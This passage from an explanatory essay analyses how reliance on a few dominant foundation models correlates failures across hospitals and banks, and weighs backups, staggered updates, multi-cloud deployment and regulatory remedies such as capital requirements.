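A backup at each hospital prevents failures, whereas variety across hospitals only spreads them out. Suppose every hospital keeps the main variant and adds a simple scoring rule based on pulse, blood pressure and current medicines, and that this backup is unavailable in one out of ten of the main variant's failures. The expected number of hospital failures falls from 10 a year to 1, and the chance that all thousand fail together falls from 1% to at most 0.1%. The backup is therefore worth having even if losses only grow in proportion to the number of failures, provided that it costs less per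 year than the nine failures it prevents.

The backup can be small, like the secondary computers that kept the A330 under control at Taipei, because it only has to cover essential work for a day or two. One simple design can also serve every hospital, so testers don't have to divide their time among four full systems. But each hospital has to notice when its main system has failed, and staff have to practise with the backup often enough to be able to use it.

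### What dominant foundation models change

When most services depend on a few foundation models, the shared fraction of failures rises. Four triage products built on one base model may have 60% of their failures in common instead of 30%, which raises the break-even in the example from 1.9 to 6. More services also fail at once. If the ambulance dispatcher and the telephone advice line depend on the same model as the hospitals, they can't help when that model fails, and *k* rises.

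Dominance also has advantages. A model with millions of users gets more testing and more fault reports than its rivals, which raises *w* for each of them. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend on one algorithm. A large supplier can also correct a hosted model in hours, which lowers *k* because a short outage may end before spare capacity runs out.

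With these changes, another product on the same base model gives almost no protection. A truly different model becomes more valuable if simultaneous outages are long, but its supplier will find it harder to match the leader's quality. The calculation supports variety only as protection against outages, because the harm from quiet errors, such as scores that are too low for patients on beta blockers, grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients affected.

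Recent measurements suggest that the shared fraction is large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI forecasting models, so three of them are worth little more than one. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose trades in 64 scenarios, then removed the part of each choice that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging any number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one.

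Similarity among models was not always harmful. In simulated markets, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every model received the same false commentary, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture might well have made the same mistake if all its models had read the same false commentary.

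AI coding tools make a second version of a program much cheaper, but the versions often share faults, as in the interceptor experiment of Ron and colleagues. If the tools also make testing cheaper, *w* falls, and this can matter more than the shared faults. With 60% of failures shared, the break-even is 6 when each version is 1.5 times as likely to fail as a single program would be, but only 1.3 when it is 1.1 times as likely. Without cheaper testing, a developer may do better to run one program and use the extra versions only for back-to-back testing.

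### Which layers to vary first

The best variation to add first is the one that prevents the most simultaneous failures without reducing how much each variant is tested. Suppose the single variant's 1% yearly chance of failure comes from a 0.5% chance of an outage at the cloud company, a 0.3% chance of a bad update and a 0.2% chance of a fault that forces hospitals to withdraw the model. Under the square rule, the harm changes as follows.

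| Change | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Send each update to 100 hospitals first, and stop if they fail | 3,000 | 30 |
| Run the same model at two cloud companies, with 500 hospitals on each | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Use two models, with 60% of their faults shared | 2,000 | 1,867 |

Staggering updates comes first because it needs no second product. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that rushed or badly done patching can add to problems (MLex, *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*, 2026). Using a second cloud company comes next because it runs the same tested model, though staff must learn two systems and the supplier must offer the model on both.

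A second model ranks last here because 60% of the faults are shared. If only 30% were, the harm would fall to about 1,520, which might justify the expense. An open-weight model, which a hospital can run on its own computers, would protect against the cloud outage and perhaps some of the model faults. According to A-Team Insight, the FSB thinks such models may ease some of the concentration among AI suppliers.

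Hospitals should keep the interface uniform because that makes every other change easier. Diversifying chip suppliers can usually wait, since a halt in supply takes months to cause problems.

### Why a firm's best choice can differ from the sector's

Suppose an outage that hits every hospital costs three times as much per hospital as a local one, so *k* is 3. Each hospital bears half of that cost, or 1.5, and neighbouring hospitals and their patients bear the rest. A hospital that stays with the dominant model has an expected cost of 1% × 1.5, or 0.015 a year. If it alone switches to a variant that fails 1.5% of the time, with 30% of those failures shared, its expected cost is 0.45% × 1.5 + 1.05% × 1, or about 0.017. All 1,000 hospitals therefore stay with the dominant model, even though the national cost would fall from 30 to 24 if they split among four such variants.

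A bank may have even less reason to be different. If it fails alone, it can lose customers to its rivals, but if every bank fails together, those customers have nowhere to go. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each firm has an incentive to use the most capable model even though a more varied mix of models would be better for everyone.

The Bank of England's *Financial stability in focus* (April 2025) warned that common weaknesses in models could lead many firms to misprice credit, and that advanced trading systems could make firms act in increasingly correlated ways. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers (ESRB 2025) analyse AI in terms of externalities, the costs that one firm's choices impose on others.

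Their remedies so far focus on information and recovery. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025) proposed indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for robust response and recovery capabilities at financial institutions and resilience among critical suppliers (FSB, 2026). European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In November 2026, European Central Bank research recommended better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. Britain already has powers over critical suppliers to finance, but it had not used them by April and the first designations were expected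 later in the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Better data would help authorities estimate the shared fraction, and recovery plans would reduce the harm of a simultaneous failure, but neither gives a bank a reason to choose a different model from its rivals. A capital requirement could, if it depended on how many of the bank's AI agents share a base model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the capital needed to cover losses at the 99% level. A single agent requires $2,245. Each agent in a fleet of 256 requires $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they all share one base model. These amounts cover only the owner's losses, so a regulator concerned with the whole sector would have to require more capital for a base model that the bank's rivals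 also use.
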